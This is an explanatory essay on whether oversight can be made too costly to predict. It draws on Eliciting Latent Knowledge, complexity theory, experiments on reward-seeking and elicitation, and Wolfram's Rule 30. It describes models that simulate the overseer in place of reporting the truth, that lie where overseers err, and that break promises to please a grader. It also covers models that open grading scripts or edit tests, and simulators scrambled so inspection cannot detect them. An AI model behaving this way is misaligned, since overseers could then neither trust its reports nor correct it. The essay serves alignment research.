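# Computational irreducibility and hardness: can oversight be made unpredictable without running it?

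## What it would take for an overseer to resist cheap prediction

In AI training, oversight means judging what a system does and adjusting it in response. The system gives an answer, an overseer approves or rejects it, and a training procedure changes the system's internal numbers to make approved answers more likely. The overseer may be a person, a group, a written procedure or another program. This works well while the overseer can tell a good answer from a bad one. It may not work when the system has information that the overseer can't check, because the overseer can then only approve what looks right.

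One proposed defence is to make predicting the overseer take far more computation than reporting the truth. A training procedure that favours using less computation should then produce a system that reports the truth. This works only if there is no shortcut predictor, meaning a method that gives the overseer's verdict with much less computation than the overseer's own process takes. Stephen Wolfram calls processes with no such shortcut "computationally irreducible". Whether an overseer could be such a process is a separate question, and it is harder to answer than it looks.

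### Two ways to fit the same verdicts

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A model is trained to say whether code is correct, using examples that a human engineer has labelled without error. The model may learn to report whether the code works, or it may equally learn to report what the engineer would say about it. Both rules score perfectly on the training examples, so no amount of grading on such examples will distinguish them. They give different answers only when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to spot. A model that learned the first rule would then answer "faulty", while one that learned the second would answer "correct".

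*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, introduced the names for the two kinds of model. A direct translator reports what the AI itself represents as true, while a human simulator predicts what the human overseer would say and gives that as its answer.

If every training label is correct, the rules "tell the truth" and "say what the questioner believes" fit the labels equally well. A wrong label favors the second rule. If the engineer passes one faulty program, for example, telling the truth no longer matches every label, but saying what the questioner believes still does. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains this for lay readers. Friedl and colleagues prove a general version. If the overseer makes mistakes during training, and the pattern of those mistakes is learnable, then every agent that stays optimal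 as its environment changes is a simulator of the overseer. The result is weaker when the overseer makes no mistakes during training, but training may still produce the simulator if the overseer would err somewhere outside the training examples.

That weaker theorem covers only training strategies that are indifferent between equally capable agents. A developer who also penalizes the model for using computation is not indifferent, so the theorem does not cover that case.

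This worry has experimental support. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of a checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; in the other, these preferences are swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. So with more training, the model's behavior depended more on what it believed the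 grader wanted. However, because the documents described the grader's preferences, the model needed almost no computation to predict them. An overseer that takes much more computation to predict might fare better.

### What a charge for computation does

Suppose training minimises a score with two parts:

score = share of verdicts the model fails to match + *c* × steps of computation per answer

Here *c* is a small penalty per step, say 10⁻¹¹, and lower scores are better. Suppose the model could learn to do any of three things. Reporting honestly takes 10,000 steps, because the model has already worked out the facts and only has to put them into words. Running the overseer's whole process inside the model takes a billion steps. Using a learned shortcut, which gives the same verdicts as the overseer by some other route, takes 1,000. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic works the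 same way for similar ones.

| What the model learns | Steps per answer | Score if no verdict is mistaken | Score if 0.5% are mistaken | Score if 2% are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporting | 10,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.0050001 | 0.0200001 |
| Running the overseer | 1,000,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Learned shortcut | 1,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 |

When verdicts are flawless, honesty beats the full simulation by a factor of 100,000 at any step penalty above zero, because both make the same number of errors and differ only in steps. When some verdicts are wrong, the size of the step penalty matters, because honesty is marked wrong for every mistake it doesn't copy. At the step penalty used here, honesty beats the full simulation only if fewer than about 1% of verdicts are wrong. A developer could raise the step penalty to tolerate more mistakes, but this risks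 training a model that skimps on work it should do.

If a model can predict the overseer with a shortcut, honesty does worse than using the shortcut in every case compared, and raising the charge for computation widens the gap. The defence therefore depends on there being no shortcut that a model could learn. The amount of computation the overseer's full process takes doesn't show whether such a shortcut exists.

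Finding the shortcut during training may take many steps, but the charge applies only to the steps the model takes for each answer. Doing a large computation once so that each later answer takes few steps is called amortization. For example, a child who spends a school year memorising the multiplication table can afterwards say what seven times eight is without calculating. If the search took 10¹⁵ steps, as many as a million full runs of the overseer, and the model then answered a trillion questions, the search would add an average of 1,000 steps per answer. Even with that included, the shortcut would take 2,000 steps per answer, a fifth of what an honest answer takes.

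### Kinds of difficulty

"Hard to predict" can mean several things, and most claims that a process has no shortcut establish a different kind of difficulty from the one an overseer needs.

A problem is worst-case hard if every fast method fails on at least some inputs, and average-case hard if every fast method fails on a sizeable share of inputs drawn from a stated distribution. For example, packing lorries is worst-case hard if every fast method fails on a few unusual loads, and average-case hard over an ordinary Monday's loads if every fast method fails on a third of them. For an overseer, the relevant distribution is the questions on which training grades the model, because being hard to predict only on questions that nobody asks would not protect it.

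A problem that is hard in the worst case may still be easy on average. The NP-complete problems are a large family in which a proposed solution is quick to check, but no one knows a fast method that always finds one. According to *Algorithmic Applications of Hypergraph and Partition Containers* (2022), many central problems in this family are easier when the input is somewhat regular, so for many natural distributions, typical inputs take exponentially less time than the worst ones. In *Average-Case Complexity* (2008), Bogdanov and Trevisan describe it as a major open question whether any worst-case assumption is enough to guarantee that NP contains problems that are hard on average. Cryptography needs such problems because its one-way functions (easy to compute, hard to invert) must resist attack on typical inputs.

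A predictor may also use information prepared in advance, which complexity theorists call advice. Advice is a stored table of limited size that may depend on the length of the question but not on which question comes up. A burglar who carries a list of a manufacturer's default lock codes is using advice. A trained neural network fits this model well, because it is in effect a fast procedure with a very large store of numbers fixed beforehand. How much advice can help depends on the number of possible questions. If each question is 40 bits long, there are about 1.1 trillion, and a complete table of yes-or-no verdicts fits in 137 gigabytes. At 100 bits there are about 10³⁰, so no practical table can cover more than a tiny fraction of them, and a predictor has to rely on some pattern in the verdicts.

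The predictor also doesn't have to be right every time; an approximation that is close enough for the purpose will do. A forecaster who says "no rain" every day in a desert, for example, is almost always correct. In the cost example, an approximate shortcut still beats honest reporting if it matches the verdicts about as often.

Two classes of problem come up repeatedly in arguments about oversight. P contains the problems that some method can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size; sorting a list of names is in P. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with an amount of memory that stays within the same kind of limit, however long the computation takes; working out which player can force a win at the board game Hex, on a board of any size, is in PSPACE. Everything in P is also in PSPACE. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved,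 that PSPACE is much larger, because a computation can reuse memory but not time. Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025) describes the first progress in fifty years, a proof by Ryan Williams that any computation can be rearranged to use memory roughly equal to the square root of its original running time. This establishes a gap between time and memory, but the gap is far too small to prove that the two classes differ.

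Proving that a problem has no fast solution is difficult because the proof must rule out every fast procedure, including those that have nothing to do with what the problem means. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, gives a deliberately silly example of a method for deciding whether a network contains a group of a given size whose members are all linked to one another. The method never looks for a group. It computes a list of numbers from the network's matrix (its eigenvalues) and checks whether some pair, at prime-numbered places in the list, lies far enough apart. This method fails, but a proof of hardness must rule it out along with infinitely many others. A shortcut for predicting an overseer's verdict could be just as unrelated to the overseer's reasoning, so failing to think of one is weak evidence that training will not produce one.

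### The five tests

These distinctions give five questions to put to any proposed overseer.

1. Is the verdict hard to predict on typical questions, and not only on the worst ones?
2. Is it still hard for a predictor that carries a large stored table?
3. Is it hard even to guess the verdict better than the base rate, meaning the success rate of always giving the commonest verdict?
4. Does the difficulty lie in the overseer's errors, and not in the truth?
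5. Can the overseer afford the process, and is honest reporting cheaper than predicting it?

The nine cases below range from a penalty on computing time to forecasting human judgement. Each ends with two or three sentences on which of these tests it passes.

Test 3 is much stricter than test 1. If every fast predictor gets a tenth of the verdicts wrong, the verdict is hard to predict in the sense of test 1, but such a predictor may still be accurate enough for a dishonest model to use. Complexity theory has a standard form of the stricter requirement. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) counts a problem as hard on average if no efficient algorithm decides random instances with a success rate significantly better than one half. Theorists can turn the weaker kind of hardness into this stronger kind. Bogdanov and Trevisan survey the methods, and the best known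 takes many separate instances and asks only whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. But an overseer who applied this method to a thousand programs would report only whether the number of faulty programs was odd or even, not which ones were faulty.

A lemma in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) helps show what test 3 requires. For any rule that answers each question yes or no, however complicated, there is a much simpler rule that gives each question a probability of yes. Coin tosses with those probabilities are nearly indistinguishable from the real answers, even to an observer using far more computation than the simple rule does. The guarantee is theoretical, because the simple rule's permitted size grows enormously as the required match gets closer. The lemma splits an overseer's verdicts into a part that takes little computation to predict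 and a remainder that looks like coin tossing to any observer with limited resources. An overseer passes test 3 only if the predictable part amounts to little more than the base rate.

### Why the difficulty has to lie in the mistakes

Test 4 is the easiest to overlook. Suppose an overseer spends a billion steps on each verdict and is right 99% of the time. An outsider who knows nothing about the subject might find the verdicts wholly unpredictable, but a model that knows the truth can predict them by assuming that each one will be correct. Its predictions will be right 99% of the time and take no more computation than honest reporting would, however many steps the overseer runs.

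So for a model that knows the answers, predicting the verdict means predicting when the overseer errs. An overseer can fail test 4 even if the questions are extremely difficult. For example, a panel might settle hard problems through months of argument but go wrong mainly on files longer than a thousand pages. A model that already knew the answers could then predict the panel's errors just by counting pages.

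Suppose 0.5% of the training verdicts in the earlier example with a computation penalty are mistaken, so that honest reporting scores 0.0050001. Now suppose a model works out the truth in 10,000 steps, then spends 500 more on a check that catches half of the overseer's mistakes, with no false alarms, and reverses its answer in those cases. The model has learned to lie where the overseer is wrong, which halves its score to about 0.0025, and it never needed to simulate the overseer. If the training verdicts contain no mistakes, the same check uses 500 steps without improving the score, so any penalty on computation will tend to remove it. The remaining danger is then a shortcut that skips working out the truth and uses less computation than honesty.

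Experiments with small models support this. In one experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a weak supervisor labelled science questions using only some of the features that a larger model had extracted from them, and a student learned from those labels using all the features. This design meant the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it became hardly more accurate. The experimenters then replaced the labels with others of equal accuracy whose errors fell at random. The student became substantially more accurate than these labels, because only the truth had a pattern it could learn. When the experimenters added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate, the student reproduced the supervisor's errors but not the random ones.

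A further trial made the weak supervisor trivial to imitate by writing its opinion into every question. The student then recovered 0.002 of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the student could reach with true labels, down from around 0.2. These results do not show that real overseers are safe. Random errors are easy to produce in a laboratory, but *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* notes that they are a poor model of human errors, which tend to have systematic causes.

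Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyze a simple class of students, which fit labels by linear methods and are scored by squared error. In the basic case the student's final error is *A* + ‖*Pe*‖², where *A* is the error the student would have made even with true labels, *e* is the supervisor's error, and *Pe* is the part of *e* that the student can represent. The part it cannot represent has no effect. In one of their examples the supervisors' average error is 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the student can represent the largest component of the supervisors' error. An overseer's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the error of the model it trains, which depends on whether that model can learn the overseer's errors. A more capable model can presumably learn more of them.

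### What the overseer can afford

Test 5 limits how long the process can be, because the overseer has to run it to produce verdicts. A million verdicts at a billion steps each come to 10¹⁵ steps, or about twelve days for one processor core running a billion steps a second. A process of 2¹⁰⁰ steps might be unpredictable, but it would take too long to ever produce a verdict. The useful range of difficulty lies between the computation needed for honest reporting and the most the overseer can carry out, which in the example is between ten thousand and a billion steps.

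Classes such as P and PSPACE are too coarse here, because a task that takes a billion steps and a shortcut that takes a thousand may both lie within P. An overseer needs a more specific guarantee that a particular computation cannot be done much faster than the known way. For years theorists assumed a number of such statements without proof, but three prominent ones were refuted in the autumn of 2026. Two concerned everyday tasks: finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. An Anthropic model found faster algorithms for both. The third was the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns the time needed to decide whether a set of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. OpenAI announced its refutation in the last week of October, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) recorded in *Computational Complexity*. Aaronson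 (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, gives the new running time as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) for *n* variables, whereas the hypothesis required an exponent proportional to *n*. For a million variables, the new exponent is about four times smaller, ignoring constants. The problem is still infeasible in practice at that size, but an overseer whose guarantee rested on the hypothesis would no longer have one.

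## The speed penalty in Eliciting Latent Knowledge

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge", the 2021 report that named the direct translator and the human simulator, also proposes separating them by penalizing computation. Christiano and colleagues argued against their own proposal and ended undecided about whether it could work. Their overseer is an ordinary person watching a video, and they add nothing to make that person harder to predict.

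### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that protects a diamond from thieves by operating the machinery in a vault. Given the footage so far from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, the AI predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted footage they rate highest. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. Some might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted footage would still look fine.

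To predict what a tampered camera will show, the AI has to represent the tampering somewhere. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" therefore proposes adding a reporter, a second output attached to the AI's internal workings that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it stays honest on scenes people can't follow.

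Suppose the AI and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which. One variable might record whether the diamond is in the vault, another the voltage on a wire. Inference means working out the likely values of the unknown variables from the known ones. Suppose also that the AI's net has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator finds the point that contains the diamond and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to do inference in the person's net, and gives the answer the person would reach. The two give identical answers on the training scenes.

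Christiano and colleagues test ideas through a game between a builder, who suggests a training method, and a breaker, who describes a possible world in which it fails. They reject a method if it fails in even one coherent world, however unlikely. Their counterexamples therefore show only that a method could fail, not that it usually would. They also assume that the training labels contain no mistakes. In an appendix, they consider the case where honesty needs an error rate as low as one in a billion. They think careful labelling might achieve this, especially if developers can find the few labels that push the reporter towards simulation and recheck or discard them.

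### Translation against simulation

The human simulator has to do inference in the person's whole network to answer even one question, while the direct translator only has to look up something the AI has already computed. A training method that penalises or caps computation should therefore favour the translator.

This advantage may not last as the AI grows. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI whose network has 10¹³ variables. If an answer depends on a thousandth of them, and each takes one step to process, translation takes 10¹⁰ steps, ten times the billion needed to run the overseer in the earlier example. The person's network stays the same size as the AI grows, so a simulator that takes a fixed number of steps would eventually be faster than translation.

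Eliciting Latent Knowledge gives a more exact example of translation growing, but in the length of a reporter's description rather than its running time. The world is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The AI tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each block of a thousand by a thousand, and they know objects by their size and behaviour, such as "size 5, moves diagonally". A translator must store each object's exact pattern of cells, so its description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator needs only a description of how objects behave, which grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator has the shorter description.

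Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, later argued to Christiano that if correct translation can be arbitrarily complex, the whole problem is intractable, so any solution has to include a reason why translation isn't that hard. Christiano replied that translation could grow without limit and still be small relative to the AI's own computation, perhaps 0.1% of it. Training the AI and its translator together might then be only slightly harder than training the AI alone. His hope relied on defining "knows" narrowly, so that the AI knows a fact only if it behaves differently depending on that fact and predicts better as a result. The translator should then need no more complexity than the part of the AI that produces this behavior, plus an amount that depends on the person's picture of the world.

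This definition may leave out facts that matter. If the AI predicts that a screen will cover the camera, it doesn't need to know what happens behind the screen to predict the footage. It might still represent a theft there, but the definition wouldn't count the theft as something the AI knows, because representing it doesn't improve the AI's predictions. Demski suggested a different test: the AI knows a fact if some short, fast program could extract it from a record of the AI's computation. He scored each program by its length plus the logarithm of its running time. By this standard, someone who owns an encrypted book doesn't know what is in it.

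Even if Christiano is right, his reply addresses whether developers can spare the computation for honest reporting, not whether a speed penalty would favour it. If translation always takes 0.1% of the AI's computation, the amount it takes still rises as the AI grows. The penalty favours honesty only if the computation needed for simulation rises at least as fast.

Christiano and colleagues suggest how matching human labels from footage alone might require more computation. Suppose the person who labels a scene also operated the vault and tried to fool an observer. The camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of, and the operator exploits number 9. The observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives the wrong answer, and training penalises it. To match the operator's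 label from the footage alone, the reporter would have to check all hundred weaknesses. If the operator could combine any three, and each combination needed its own check, there would be 161,700 combinations to check.

No reporter can do perfect inference over everything a person might think of, so this simulator approximates it, and more computation lets it match more labels. The AI has already worked out which weakness the operator used, because predicting the footage required it. The direct translator can reuse that work, which may save more computation as the AI grows. The operator can also produce the label easily, having chosen the plan. The setup therefore has one thing an unpredictable overseer needs, which is a verdict that is easy for the overseer to give but hard for an outsider to reconstruct.

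### Cheaper ways to reach the same answer

The argument works only if the training questions are hard to answer by human inference. If exact inference is feasible, the simulator again needs only a fixed amount of computation, and translation needs more than that once the AI is large enough. Exact inference isn't feasible in general. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which nobody can read from the scrambled text alone. But a question doesn't help if it is also too hard for the AI. Suppose the camera shows an encrypted message and the question is whether it orders a theft. A simulated person can't tell, but the AI can't decrypt the message either, so the translator has no answer to look up. Both reporters fail, and training on the question doesn't favor either one.

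Useful questions are ones the AI has already answered for itself, the overseer labels correctly, and a simulated person could answer only after a long computation. Translation must also be the best way to save that computation, because training will instead make a small change to the simulator if that saves more. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever dataset would meet these conditions, and they found this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones.

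"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also proposes penalizing the reporter for all the computation behind the values it reads, including the AI's own, which shows what such a change to the simulator could look like. The AI computes the predicted footage last, since it has no reason to continue after that. The simulator needs the footage, while the translator can often stop earlier, once the AI has computed what happens to the diamond.

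In the counterexample, a skilled robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, the person will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still uncertain. A reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that the person will think so. Such a reporter would be a shortcut predictor, because it would finish sooner than an honest reporter and could reach the person's verdict without going through the person's reasoning.

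The AI may also do much of the computation the simulator needs. An AI that predicts a world with people in it needs some model of how people think, and the reporter could use that model instead of building its own. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this but set it aside, because a reporter could learn to simulate people even without such help. But it matters a great deal for a speed penalty, which was supposed to favor the translator because the AI had already done the inference. If the AI has also worked out what the person will say, looking that up may take no more steps than looking up the truth.

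### Checking answers against one another

Christiano and colleagues thought that penalizing computation was more plausible if the overseer also compared the reporter's answers across many scenes, instead of only checking one scene at a time. Two scenes might have almost the same actions and footage, except that the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the first looks suspicious, because it seems to describe what people can see rather than what happened.

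To pass such checks, a dishonest reporter has to keep its answers consistent with those it would give about other scenes, without knowing which ones the overseer will choose. A scene with twenty details that could each go one of two ways has over a million versions. An honest reporter doesn't need to consider any of them, because true answers about similar scenes should be consistent without planning, and so honesty might take the least computation.

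Eliciting Latent Knowledge raises two doubts about this. The first is that a consistent false story probably always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. In practice, several consistent stories often fit the same evidence, and people choose between them partly by preferring simple ones. The second is that a reporter could probably find a false story quickly in some possible worlds. Passing the checks depends mostly on how people think, so the effort it takes need not grow with the AI, whereas the effort of translation may. The paper presents this argument as far from watertight and leaves open that some check might still give honesty a large advantage. Christiano put the chance that the whole problem has a worst-case solution at about 50%.

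### Two overseers, one harder to describe

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had worked on a different way to make an overseer hard to imitate. This approach measures a model by the number of bits needed to describe it rather than by its running time, and it assumes that training tends to find models with short descriptions.

In his example, describing the AI's picture of the world takes a trillion bits. Turning that picture into honest answers takes another 10,000, because a translator has to encode what words mean. A human simulator only has to find the part of the picture that predicts a person's answer, which takes 1,000. It therefore needs 9,000 fewer bits than the translator, and training would reach it first.

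Christiano first recovers those bits by giving the model two outputs and requiring them to agree on a small set of carefully labelled questions. If one output is honest and the other predicts a person, they can agree only if the predicted person uses language correctly. He estimates that one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible descriptions of people would pass, so requiring agreement saves 10,000 of the bits needed to describe people. The two outputs take 11,000 bits to describe, and subtracting the 10,000 saved leaves 1,000, the same as for the simulator alone.

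The second step uses two overseers to break this tie. The simple overseer is a person who answers from what they have seen. The complex overseer also uses camera recordings, many people's accounts and AI systems, and catches some of the simple overseer's mistakes. The model's first output must match a larger dataset that includes these corrections. The agreement requirement still covers only the small set, on which both overseers are right. In Christiano's figures, predicting the simple overseer takes 1,000 bits, predicting the complex one takes 2,000, and honest translation takes 10,000.

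| First output | Second output | Bits to describe both | Bits saved by agreement | Net cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Predicts simple overseer | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest | Predicts complex overseer | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Honest | Honest | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Predicts complex overseer | Predicts complex overseer | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Predicts complex overseer | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
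| Predicts complex overseer | Predicts simple overseer | At least 2,000 | Assumed under 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Predicts simple overseer | Any | – | – | Doesn't fit the corrected labels |

The combination that fits the labels in the fewest bits has an honest first output. Its advantage depends on the complex overseer taking more bits to predict than the simple one. Christiano expected this because the complex overseer gets help from AI systems as large as the model in training. A model can't easily simulate something its own size, so it would need a trickier method, such as working out how a game between several copies of itself would end. He worried mainly that predicting the simple overseer efficiently might need similar tricks. If both overseers took 2,000 bits, an honest output paired with the simple overseer would take 12,000 − 10,000 = 2,000 bits, the same as predicting the complex overseer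 with both outputs, so training would not favor honesty.

The argument also assumes that the complex overseer has no shortcut predictor. Christiano described his assumptions as somewhat heroic, and the first step turned out to have problems. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which its author wrote after working on the idea with Christiano, lists several ways to break it. The agreement check saves 10,000 bits only because so few descriptions of people would pass it. If the check covers just the training examples, a model can replace it with a different condition, such as requiring one part of each example to predict another part. That condition may already determine most of how the people in the model use language. Adding the agreement check then saves very little, which is not enough to offset the extra bits needed to specify the honest output.

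Checking agreement on every possible question might avoid this, but the check needs an exception for questions a person could not be expected to understand. A model can exploit the exception by describing people who understand nothing. Every question then falls under the exception, and the two outputs never have to agree. Such people take very few bits to describe, so passing the check is no longer rare and the saving disappears. The author considered this problem close to fatal for the revised version.

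### Detecting a simulator

If a speed penalty can't rule out a human simulator, developers might try to recognise one by looking inside it. Many people suggested ways to do this in a contest that the Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, ran in early 2022. *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000.

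A human simulator must contain some description of how people reason. Several contestants proposed training a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, and penalising the reporter if this worked well. An honest reporter should be less useful for this. The Alignment Research Center responded with an obfuscated simulator, which still gives a person's answers but whose workings are too scrambled to help predict anything else about people. Cryptographers think a very strong kind of scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, is plausible. It would prevent anyone from learning much more from a program's code than from running it. Much weaker scrambling would defeat these proposals.

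Scrambling a simulator adds steps, so this counterexample assumes that simulation takes far fewer steps than honest reporting. In the earlier example, the learned shortcut took 1,000 steps and honest reporting took 10,000, so a scrambled shortcut would still be faster if scrambling slowed it by less than a factor of ten. The counterexample therefore leaves open whether penalizing computation could work. It does show that inspecting the reporter is unlikely to make up for the difference when honest reporting takes far more computation.

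Computation also mattered for one of the prize-winning ideas. Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and others suggested compressing the AI's internal state before the reporter sees it, keeping what is needed to answer questions and discarding what would reveal the person's beliefs. The Alignment Research Center replied that the most efficient compression might itself use a human simulator to work out which possible worlds the person would consider likely and give those the shortest codes. The most direct way to do this is to list every possible world, which takes far too much computation. Approximations that need less computation exist in some settings, but the Center was unsure whether one would exist in general. It agreed that the proposal seemed to make a dishonest reporter's task harder.

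### Evidence from trained models

These arguments concern hypothetical AIs and don't establish which rule a real one learns. Two studies from 2026 bear on that question, although neither penalized its models for the computation they used.

The promise-breaking experiment described earlier was part of a larger project by Højmark and colleagues. Most of the project concerned harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, where a model has no strong reason to prefer either option. The researchers compared four possible authorities: OpenAI's grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. They trained 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions of disagreement. Each copy read about 9,200 invented documents in which the two authorities preferred opposite styles.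 The researchers needed this disagreement because, in earlier trials that described only one authority's preference, models tended to infer that the others shared it, which made it impossible to tell whom a model was trying to please.

Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more than earlier ones did. When two other authorities disagreed, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little during training, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing documents. The researchers found a similar pattern in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In one style comparison, reversing the preferences shifted the original gpt-oss-120b towards the grader's choice by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating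 version by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 points for the original and 15 for the cheating version.

Instead of predicting the grader, some of the o3 checkpoints also searched for or opened the grading script, in up to a third of attempts on evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking. An overseer that takes a billion steps to simulate offers little protection if the model can open a file that describes what it checks. Models also don't always mention the grader in their written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of being graded, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

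The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. It doesn't show that models learned to simulate a grader's reasoning step by step.

The second study, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), tests the hope behind the original vault proposal, that a reporter trained on easy questions will stay honest on hard ones. It compares this approach with methods that use no labels, using two sizes of the language model Llama 3.1. Several methods use a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity used to score how true a statement is. In the easy-to-hard method, the researchers fitted the probe to labelled comparisons of size and applied it to harder material.

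One test used school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. The researchers picked one solution at random and stated in the prompt that a character agreed with it. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers instead added punctuation to one solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when they changed its tense, most stayed within 2. In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Every method except one family of combined probes followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth.

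The easy-to-hard probe did better at telling safe computer commands from malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues scored methods on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When at least 99% of the unlabelled examples were safe, the easy-to-hard probe reached 0.87 with the larger model, and no other method exceeded 0.75. With the smaller model it reached only 0.67. So training on easy questions can sometimes carry over to hard ones, but no method did well reliably. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that when the researchers mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, one method marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

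None of these methods had to simulate an overseer, because the competing signal was already in the text or in the model's internal activity. A probe for political leaning uses the same number of steps as a probe for truth, so a speed penalty could not have distinguished them.

Of the five tests, an ordinary human overseer clearly meets only part of the last one, the requirement that the overseer be practical to use. Nobody has shown that such a person's verdicts are hard to predict on typical training questions, whether or not the predictor has a large stored table, or that it is hard to guess them more accurately than the base rate allows. An encrypted message is hard because the truth is hard to find, and that doesn't make the person's mistakes harder to predict.

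## Wolfram's cellular automata

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, has spent four decades studying processes that might be hard to predict. His cellular automata are programs small enough to run with a pencil, and for some of them nobody has found a way to learn the outcome without running them.

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), with a rule for producing the next row. The colour of a new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours. These three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule gives a result for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbers them by reading the eight results as a binary number. The results for Rule 30, for example, are 00011110, which is 30 in binary.

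| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Running Rule 30 by hand

In Rule 30, as Rowland describes it in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, if a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite of that colour.

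The automaton starts with one black cell on an endless white row. The white cell to its left has a black right neighbour, so it takes the opposite colour to its white left neighbour and turns black. The starting cell is black and has a white left neighbour, so it stays black. The white cell to the right has a white right neighbour, so it copies the black cell on its left. The next row therefore has three black cells. In the row after that, the centre cell turns white because it and its left neighbour were both black.

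| Step | Row | Centre cell |
|---|:---:|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 1 |
| 2 | 11001 | 0 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 1 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 1 |

These rows contain 1, 3, 3, 6, 4 and 9 black cells, matching the counts on MathWorld. The pattern soon stops looking orderly, and the centre column looks like a series of coin tosses. Of its first billion cells, 500,025,038 are black and 499,974,962 are white.

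### The third prize question

Wolfram conjectured that most automata with complicated behaviour are computationally irreducible. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), he offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column of Rule 30: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether half its cells are black in the long run, and whether finding the *n*th cell takes effort that grows at least in proportion to *n*. Running the rule directly takes about *n*² cell updates. Wolfram strongly suspects that the answer to the third question is yes. He tried without success to train a neural network to compute the column with less work, and his statistical tests found no significant departure from randomness.

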